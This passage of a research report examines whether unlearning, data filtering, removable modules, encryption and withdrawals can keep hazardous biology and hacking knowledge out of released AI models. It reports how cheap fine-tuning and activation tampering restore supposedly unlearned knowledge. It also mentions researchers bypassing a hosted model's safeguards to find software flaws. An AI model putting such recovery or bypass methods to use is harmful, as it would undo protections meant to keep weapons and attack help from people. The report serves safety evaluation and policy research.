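To answer a question, a model has to process it, retrieve the relevant knowledge and turn that into an answer. A fault in any of these steps lowers the score, even if the knowledge is intact. RMU causes a fault near the beginning of this process. If someone can repair that fault without teaching the model the answers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

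Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this on the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had published. That version scored 29.9% on hazardous biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A very small amount of further training on text that did not contain the answers brought the score back to 61.6%. In another test, they changed only the computation while the model was running, not the weights, and the score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original. Since this added no knowledge, RMU can't have removed much.

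They compared RMU with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions. After the same small amount of further training, the model with safety training scored 57.0%, so RMU had offered no more protection than refusals. A third model, unlearned with a method called NPO, recovered somewhat less, scoring 52.7%, but unlearning had already lowered its general knowledge score by six points. More training on the same kind of text fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

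### A test that separates hiding from removal

Recovering answers through further training doesn't prove that the model still held them, because the training may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing when one war ended, for example, doesn't help anyone guess whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

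In one recovery test, researchers applied an unlearning method to all the facts in a set, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model answers questions about that fifth correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining. The retraining must have undone a general tendency to get such questions wrong and exposed knowledge that was still there.

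Their definition of complete removal is strict. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would have to give no clue about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a recovery rate. They divided the unlearned model's score on the held-back facts by the score of the original model after the same retraining. If the original scores 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. With four possible answers, a model that only guesses would still have a recovery rate of 31% in this example.

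Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods. The methods were RMU, training the model to make the unwanted texts less likely, and training it on wrong answers. For all three, the recovery rate was at least 88% for knowledge from the original training, including a selection of the WMDP questions. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even at a strength that ruined the model's other abilities, RMU left most of the information about the dates of historical events recoverable.

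The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had a recovery rate below 35%, not far from guessing, although RMU's stayed high. As a check, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-back ones, so the retraining had revealed very little.

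This matters for the right to erasure because names and birthdays are typical personal data. A company that fine-tuned a model on its customer records may have a fair chance of removing one record, while a developer whose model learned someone's birthday from the web during its original training probably does not. But Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and they suggest that researchers who test unlearning methods on such facts may overestimate how well the methods work.

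A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. A method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for capabilities. Programming skill, for example, doesn't divide into independent parts, so retraining on one part would help with the rest whether or not the model had kept the skill.

### Eight methods and 65 altered models

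It was possible that RMU was simply a weak method. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore compared eight unlearning methods, using 65 models derived from Llama 3 8B. They tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. These are the results for the original model and four of the methods, with each method represented by its best model:

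| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

RR scored highest on a measure that rises when a method removes unwanted knowledge and falls when it damages other abilities. It lowered the model's hazardous biology score by 44 points, but tampering restored 40 of them. For every method that left the model usable, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points with at most 16 steps of further training, each step being one adjustment of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points.

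Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, blocked recovery of most of the knowledge. But the TAR model could hardly write a coherent answer, so its resistance is of little use.

All 65 models came from the same original model, which has eight billion weights and is small by today's standards. Larger models might behave differently, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to apply to them, but these results give no reason to think larger models would be harder to restore.

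### Tamper resistance in 2026

Developers of newer methods have reported much greater tamper resistance, meaning that the unlearning is harder to undo. Some claim that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares these claims with tests by other researchers, in which even the most resistant methods withstood only several hundred training steps. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

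The gap probably comes from how developers test. A developer knows which attacks the method has to survive and can train the model against them, while an outsider can try different ones. Casper and colleagues observe that safeguards that withstand some kinds of tampering often fail against others, and that researchers have no standard set of attacks for testing them.

They also doubt that requiring many steps would be much of an obstacle, because several thousand may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to get than computing time, but they say it isn't clear whether this would delay anyone for long.

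Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to 25 August 2026, find that an unlearning method's reported success depends heavily on how researchers define the unwanted material, which other data they use and which recovery tests they run. They propose that a claim of removal should hold for every specified way the information could come back, under every specified form of access, and after later updates. If a test is missing, they treat the claim as unsupported.

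This standard is especially hard to meet for models that can search files or keep notes on earlier conversations. A hospital's AI assistant could unlearn Anna's diagnosis and then find it again in a summary it had saved. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone can't show that such a system has removed the data.

### What unlearning is good for

Unlearning is most useful for models that a company runs on its own servers. Users can't change the weights, so the relevant results are those for prompt attacks. In the tests by Che and colleagues, the best prompt attack raised the RR model's score only from 26% to 28%. A better prompt might raise it further, but this is a substantial improvement over a model that retains the knowledge and is only trained to refuse requests for it.

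Customers who fine-tune a model on its developer's servers could bring back the unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning again after fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model. The developer could also keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists and security researchers, who would otherwise lose a useful tool.

Unlearning still has some benefit for open weights, though a smaller one. A person who runs the model as downloaded gets less help with a weapon, and many people don't know how to train a model or wouldn't bother. Unlearning can also help where leaving hazardous texts out of the training data does not. A model trained without such texts can still answer questions about one that a user pastes into the prompt. According to Casper and colleagues, some unlearning methods also blocked this, at least until someone tampered with the model.

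The recovery tests may also overstate the danger. They mostly count correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. A restored score is strong evidence that the facts are still in the weights, but weaker evidence that the model would help an attacker in practice.

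Distillation might make unlearning more durable. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to use an unlearned model as the teacher. The student starts from random weights and learns only from what the teacher produces, so it should have little opportunity to pick up hidden knowledge that never shows in the teacher's answers. That would leave less for an attacker to recover. The student could still learn harmless knowledge from which a capability could be rebuilt. Distillation also takes far more computation than a short round of RMU because it requires training another model.

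### What happens to earlier downloads

Every unlearning method, including exact unlearning, produces a new file and leaves earlier downloads unchanged. If a company publishes a model in January and an unlearned version in July, an attacker doesn't need the recovery methods described above, because the January file still contains all the knowledge and may still be available from a mirror. The company also can't make that file unreadable by destroying a key, as it could with an encrypted ledger entry.

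The company can ask known users to delete the January file, but Xu and colleagues point out that an outside party's confirmation doesn't verify that the data is gone from that party's systems.

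## Leaving hazardous knowledge out before release

Unlearning can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of every copy has to act before release. It can filter hazardous texts out of the training data, much as a company can avoid erasure problems by never writing personal data to a blockchain. It can also train the model so that the hazardous knowledge collects in a separate module, and withhold that module, which resembles storing personal data off the chain. Or it can publish part of the model in encrypted form and withhold the key, as a data controller can with a ledger entry. Researchers have tested filtering much more thoroughly than the other two methods.

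### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch to find out whether filtering could keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons, even after someone else had tampered with the weights. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Its filter had to get through more than 400 million documents, and worked in two stages:

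1. A program searched every document for about 6,000 terms typical of texts on dangerous biology. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 scientific papers. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. The program discarded those above a set threshold.

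For example, a hospital's hygiene leaflet might contain two of the terms, and the classifier should then let it through. The word search took little computation and handled most documents, so the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. Only the filtering differed, so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the data. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final phase. For the "weak filter" model, the team used the classifier in the final phase only, and discarded 5% of the documents there.

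### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues had published alongside RMU. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, while random guessing should get 25%. Some of the scores in the unlearning experiments may therefore reflect good guessing as well as knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

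On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did clearly worse than the unfiltered model but still somewhat better than chance. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, while the weak filter had no notable effect. EleutherAI was surprised that removing around a tenth of the training data did so little damage, and it now thinks developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

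For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, called RR in the tests by Che and colleagues, works on a finished model and scrambles its activations on hazardous text in a similar way to RMU. Before any tampering, it performed about as well as filtering, suppressing the knowledge better on multiple-choice questions and slightly less well on the harder version. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to filter.

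### Up to 10,000 steps of further training

The difference appeared when the team trained the models further on the kind of papers the test questions came from. This attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training, while the filtered models stayed below that level throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

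EleutherAI counts a model as resistant if it still scores lower than the unfiltered one after the attack. The filtered models did learn from the papers, and their scores rose. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to work against an unlimited amount of good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little data.

That hope depends on the data being hard to get, because computing power is easy to get. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent. But the attackers in this experiment also had a ready-made collection of relevant papers that experts had sorted. Someone without training in biology might struggle to assemble one, while a group with a few trained biologists probably wouldn't.

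In another test, the team trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that filtering does more than hide knowledge. The result also matters in practice because many people fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes and could remove a weaker safeguard without noticing.

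One attack partly succeeded. Altering a filtered model's activations while it was running raised its multiple-choice score considerably, but not its score on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also tried to improve on filtering by adding falsified biology papers to the final training phase, hoping that the model would learn wrong answers, but this often raised the scores instead of lowering them.

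### Hazardous information in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they are supplied in its prompt. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model write a question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question (closed-book), but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when also given the abstract (open-book).

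Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of such text wherever it comes from, largely closed this gap in a filtered model. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point when a single abstract contains the answer, but it is less convincing for today's AI agents, which can search for papers themselves, work through dozens of them and explain the results to a beginner.

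For a model on a company's own servers, the same weakness can be an advantage. EleutherAI suggests that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, such as virologists. With open weights, anyone can connect the model to any database they have.

### Where filtering has worked less well

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. It used a classifier to find texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed them, and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the model's lead over random guessing by 33%. If guessing gives 25%, filtering would lower a score of 40% to 35%. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that filtering preserved beneficial capabilities. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison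 with *Deep Ignorance*, but most of the measured harmful knowledge evidently came from texts that Anthropic's filter missed or that looked harmless.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss is a less encouraging case. Casper and colleagues cite research that found its filtering ineffective, and conclude that success may depend on implementation details. Developers rarely publish those details, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. A developer may also notice that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

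How well filtering works also depends on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and has done less against narrow scientific topics, toxic language and the willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, appears in a small share of documents, so a model trained without them can't learn it. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any part of its training data.

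Hacking lies somewhere in between, because it takes both specialised knowledge and general programming skill.

### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. It introduced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

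*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security-related texts in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version with the security material left in, to measure the effect of removing it.

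In Moonshot's test, a model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and a recently disclosed flaw to exploit. It succeeds if it can make the program run any code it likes, and it has three attempts. These are the scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
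| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves well over twice as many as its predecessor. The score rose by almost 48 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, compared with 57 if Moonshot had not made the cuts. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from training that Moonshot had tried to strip of everything about security.

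Some security material may have slipped through. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training data. This makes it a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, in which the models never saw the filtered texts. But K3 had the same background and solved only a third of the tasks. The most likely explanation for the rest is that general programming practice also teaches a model to hack. Fixing a bug and exploiting one both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails, and making repeated attempts.

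If so, stricter filtering of security texts would have brought limited gains, and Moonshot could have gone much further only by giving up part of the model's programming ability. Leaving material out is less reliable for a model than for a ledger, because a model can acquire a capability that none of its training texts describe.

In defence of the release, Moonshot says that the public has had access to stronger proprietary models for three months or more, and that open weights help organisations find flaws in old software that nobody reviews. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) roughly supports the first claim. AISI had both models attack three simulated computer networks, and K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached this level before. The comparison offers little reassurance to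 a hospital with outdated software, though, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block an attacker's account, while Moonshot cannot do this to attackers who run the weights on their own computers.

Moonshot's comparison of two finished models does not show how quickly someone could regain the lost 9.5 points by training the released one on security tasks. Few people could attempt this with such a large model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, note that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, but that one capable team could do it and publish the result for everyone else.

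### Collecting the knowledge in a removable module

With filtering, nobody gets a model with the hazardous knowledge, not even the virologists and security researchers who need it. Training a second model for them would nearly double the developer's costs. Several research teams have therefore tried to produce both versions in a single training run by controlling which weights learn from which texts.

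In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. In simplified form, each step changes a weight w to

w′ = w − η · g

Here g, the gradient, indicates how the weight affects the model's error on the current text, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2024, adds a factor m:

w′ = w − η · m · g

The factor m depends on both the weight and the text. Suppose a developer reserves a small part of the model as a module for virology. When the model trains on a text labelled as virology, m is 1 for the weights in the module and 0 for all the others, so only the module learns from it. When the model trains on a recipe, the main part learns as usual. After training, the developer deletes the module from the version it publishes and keeps a complete version for approved users.

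Gradient routing can also cope with some labelling errors. If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With gradient routing, the module is already good at predicting such texts, so it tends to take up much of what the model learns from the unlabelled paper, and deleting the module removes that knowledge too.

The experiments so far have been small. The largest model in the work by Cloud and colleagues had about 0.7 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 4,000 times as many. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a refined version of Cloud's method, called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to a module. When some of the training data was mislabelled, their method removed biology with less loss of other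 knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. Newer work on modular pretraining also aims to put selected capabilities into modules that a developer can withhold, but Tse and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

A developer can still delete a withheld module years later because it never gave out a copy, as with personal data in an off-chain database. No method applied to the published weights can offer this. Deletion remains possible only as long as nobody steals the module and approved users run it on the developer's servers.

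Modules probably share the main weakness of filtering. If a model learns to hack largely from ordinary programming tasks, that ability will end up in the main part of the model, and deleting a security module won't remove it. Routing all programming texts into the module would solve this, but deleting the module would then leave the published model unable to program.

### Encrypted weights and keys held in hardware

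A developer could also publish the whole model and encrypt the hazardous part. Everyone would download the same file, but only people with the key could use all of it. In one variant, the key sits inside the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, and the processor decrypts the weights only for an authorised user. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising, but nobody has yet shown that they work for a frontier model.

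A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so encryption doesn't protect them while the model is running. An approved user who has the key on an ordinary computer can copy the decrypted weights from memory to a new file that needs no key. That file will still work after the developer destroys its own copy of the key.

Keeping the key in the processor is meant to prevent this, because the user never sees the key or the decrypted weights. But the user owns the processor and can spend as long as they like looking for a flaw in it. If one person succeeds and publishes the key, everyone who downloaded the file can unlock it. The developer can use a new key for later downloads, but it can't change the encryption of files that people already have. Giving each customer a different key would help the developer find out who leaked the weights, but it wouldn't remove the leaked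 copy.

A controller that encrypts a ledger entry is in a better position than a developer that encrypts a module of a model. When someone asks for erasure, nobody needs the entry any more, so the controller can destroy the only key. The developer wants approved users to keep using the module, so working keys have to exist for as long as it is useful, possibly in thousands of processors. Even if the developer destroys every key, strangers still hold the encrypted module and can try to break the encryption later. They couldn't do that if the developer had left the module out of the file.

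## What happened when released models were withdrawn

A developer can withdraw a model by deleting its download page, which stops further supply. A recall would also have to reach the copies people already have. The EU's AI Act provides for both, but there seems to be no case so far of anyone recalling an open-weight model. Withdrawals have happened several times since 2023, mostly on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models:

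| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Reason | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, a language model from Meta | 24 February 2023, to approved researchers only | Meta asked websites to remove leaked copies from March 2023 | Someone had leaked it | About a week after release |
| WizardLM-2, a language model from Microsoft | 15 April 2024 | About a day later | Its developers had skipped a required test for toxic output | Almost at once |
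| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from Runway | October 2022 | 29 August 2024 | "Planned deprecation", after reports linking it to child abuse images | By 7 September 2024 at the latest |
| Models of real people on the platform Civitai | From November 2022 | From May 2025 | Pressure from payment processors | From May 2025, partly before the deletion |
| VibeVoice, a speech generator from Microsoft | 25 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | Misuse | Within days |

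How long a model had been online made little difference to whether copies survived. People kept copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been available for almost two years, and of WizardLM-2, which had been available for about a day. WizardLM-2's licence allowed anyone to redistribute it, so the people who put it back online weren't breaking its terms. Its developers said they would run the test they had missed and release the model again, but apparently never did.

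Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone leaked the files on a file-sharing network. Copies have stayed online since. A developer who gives a hazardous module only to approved users runs the same risk, because a single recipient can make the file public.

Microsoft withdrew only part of VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. The project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), says Microsoft removed the code because people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It doesn't describe the misuse, though it lists impersonation and fraud among the risks. In May 2026 the page still linked to the weights of a smaller version, with only the online demo disabled. A larger version had disappeared from Microsoft's pages, but users had saved it and the code and put both back online.

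### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's huge index of online images, which had been used to train the model, contained links to child sexual abuse images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION took the index offline immediately, deleted more than 2,000 links and published a cleaned version eight months later. Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it, and the Stanford report's author called for their withdrawal. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face days after another researcher asked why it was still there. The company said only that it was retiring models and code that nobody had actively maintained.

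Runway could delete only its own page. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai had also been hosting the model. A group of users put up a copy on Hugging Face itself, and its *SD v1.5 community* page shows that they last updated it on 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. The copy was still available in November 2025, when its download counter stood at 2.36 million.

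Raw download counts are inflated because software often downloads the same file repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted each user at most once a day. Among models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, the users' copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4% of all downloads, and another copy came fifth with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

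Even these figures probably overstate how many people chose to download the withdrawn model. Longpre and colleagues left older models out of the ranking because outdated programs keep fetching them automatically. But a re-uploaded model gets a new date, so the ranking still included the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the model dates from 2022.

Hugging Face left both copies online under nearly the original name. The case is therefore strong evidence that a developer's withdrawal achieves little by itself, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a platform also tries to keep a model off its site.

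### The models deleted from Civitai

Civitai is a platform that hosts adapters, small files of additional weights that change what a larger image generator produces. Many of them made the generator imitate a particular person, usually a woman and often without her consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as depicting a celebrity, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. The label was used loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

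In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. Users had begun to organise an archive earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and the announcement sped up their work. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that moved them in batches.

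404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced copies of models that Civitai had deleted, using a list from two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, and over 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules did not explicitly forbid nonconsensual models of real people, and the company didn't respond to 404 Media's questions.

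About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on this one platform within a few months. The rest may be on other websites or personal computers, and some may be gone. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes that a platform can't fully recall what it has already let people download, however strict its later rules.

This is also the only one of the five cases with a count of both what disappeared and what came back. The others are known partly because the models were popular and people noticed the copies. An obscure model that few people have downloaded may well vanish unreported when its developer deletes it. None of the five models was withdrawn because it might help someone with pathogens or cyberattacks, and platforms might search more thoroughly for copies of one that was.

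### How copies multiply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) measured how often people on Hugging Face repackage language models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. These models had not been withdrawn, but they show how many places a model can spread to without its creator's involvement.

The researchers searched for typical keywords and the pages of known producers, and found 17,727 candidate repositories (model pages with their files). Among these, a language model identified 3,471 original models without safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Most repackagers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

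That makes 2.4 copies per original on average. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9.

More than a thousand accounts published originals, most of them only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies. A platform would therefore reduce the supply more by acting against a few repackagers than by pursuing hundreds of producers. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs states that these models persist elsewhere as further copies, but doesn't say how many of the 936 it found again. It bases its claim that models survive removal mainly on the number of copies, and much less on tracking models after removal.

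The counts have other weaknesses. They cover only Hugging Face, so they miss Chinese platforms and private collections. Nobody checked the language model's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure its error rate. The figures count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so the same model can appear several times.

Compression changes a file's hash, as fine-tuning does, so a search by hash, like the Spanish authority's search for the leaked patient data, would miss compressed copies. Tse and colleagues mention other methods, such as using a model's weights to identify which earlier model it descends from, or adding a watermark that survives later changes to the weights. These could help a platform find copies on its own pages, but not copies stored on private computers.

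### Licence terms that get lost on the way

A developer could also try to control copies through the licence. Under Stable Diffusion's licence, for instance, users should make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But a licence can only influence people who know it applies to them. Many people use a version that someone else has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and they may not know that the original licence applies.

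Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well licence terms survive when new models are derived from released ones. They recorded all 2.1 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives. They selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or writing malware, and checked whether the 133,812 models descended from them still showed such restrictions.

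The share that did so halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. After h steps, the fitted curve gives

share = 2^(−h/1.31)

which is 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Suppose a company bans the use of its model for malware. Someone fine-tunes the model on medical texts, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third compresses it. The chance that the compressed model's page still mentions a restriction is about one in five. By the seventh step, the public information was sufficient to determine the terms of only 9% of the descendants.

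Xu, Ye and colleagues attribute this to how models are shared. A model's abilities pass to its derivatives through the weights, but each new uploader has to add the licence text again. They found that licence terms held up better among Python software packages, which list the other packages they depend on. Strict terms also weakened over the first two steps there, but then levelled off.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application using it. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, were kept the whole way in 95.1% of cases. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a licence problem in 55.46% of 908,449 connected models. That figure includes pages that list no licence, so much of it may be due to carelessness rather than attempts to escape the terms.

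Xu, Ye and colleagues point out that a missing label doesn't cancel the obligation. Their data come from one platform at one time. In one remedy they simulated, Hugging Face would require every model to declare a licence. If 75% of the models now lacking a declaration supplied one, most descendants would become impossible to check after about twenty steps on average, instead of seven. For a withdrawal, though, the label matters mainly for reaching people. Someone who runs a compressed copy of a merged model may not know that it descends from a model that its developer wants deleted.

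### The odds that everyone deletes

Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy and the developer manages to contact them all. Each would delete the copy with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them do so is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. To have even a 50% chance that none does, each person would have to delete with a probability of about 0.9993.

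A thousand downloads is a small number. The celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 440 downloads each, and a major language model has far more. A 99% compliance rate is also very optimistic for a request that nobody can check, although criminal penalties for possessing certain models might raise compliance.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. If all the holders got the same court order or read the same warning, many might delete together, which would improve the odds that every copy disappears. But the people who archived the Civitai models also acted together, to keep them. If one holder is determined to keep the file, the probability that all copies disappear is zero, even if the other 999 delete theirs.

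### Why removal can still hinder casual users

A removal can still be an obstacle for people who don't know where to find a copy. On Hugging Face, the archived Civitai models had names like "Test model", which hid them from moderators but also from most users. A search for the celebrity's name didn't find them. According to 404 Media, users had to look up the old name, link or hash on a separate website. A teenager who wants to make fake pictures of a classmate or a singer may never find that website.

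The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a much smaller obstacle. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, the user aki0327 wrote that they could not continue their project because the model's page was gone, and asked for access. A reply told them that Runway had deleted the page and named another one with the same content.

10a Labs provides broader evidence that convenience matters. It found 1,643 applications on the software platform GitHub that used or recommended language models without safeguards, a quarter of them openly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, as a service for installing such models with one command matured, but the supply of models didn't jump until November. 43% of the applications mentioned this service in their documentation, while 14% mentioned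 direct downloads from Hugging Face.

This is a correlation, and interest in AI applications was growing everywhere in 2025. Still, it suggests that many developers take whatever is easiest to install, so removing a model from the most convenient services could reduce its use even if copies remain elsewhere. No study appears to have compared misuse before and after a removal, which would be the most direct evidence.

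Fewer casual users probably means fewer fake nude pictures, but a group planning to attack a hospital network would presumably ask in a forum, as aki0327 did.

### A hosted model switched off within hours

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that ran only on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

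Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order.

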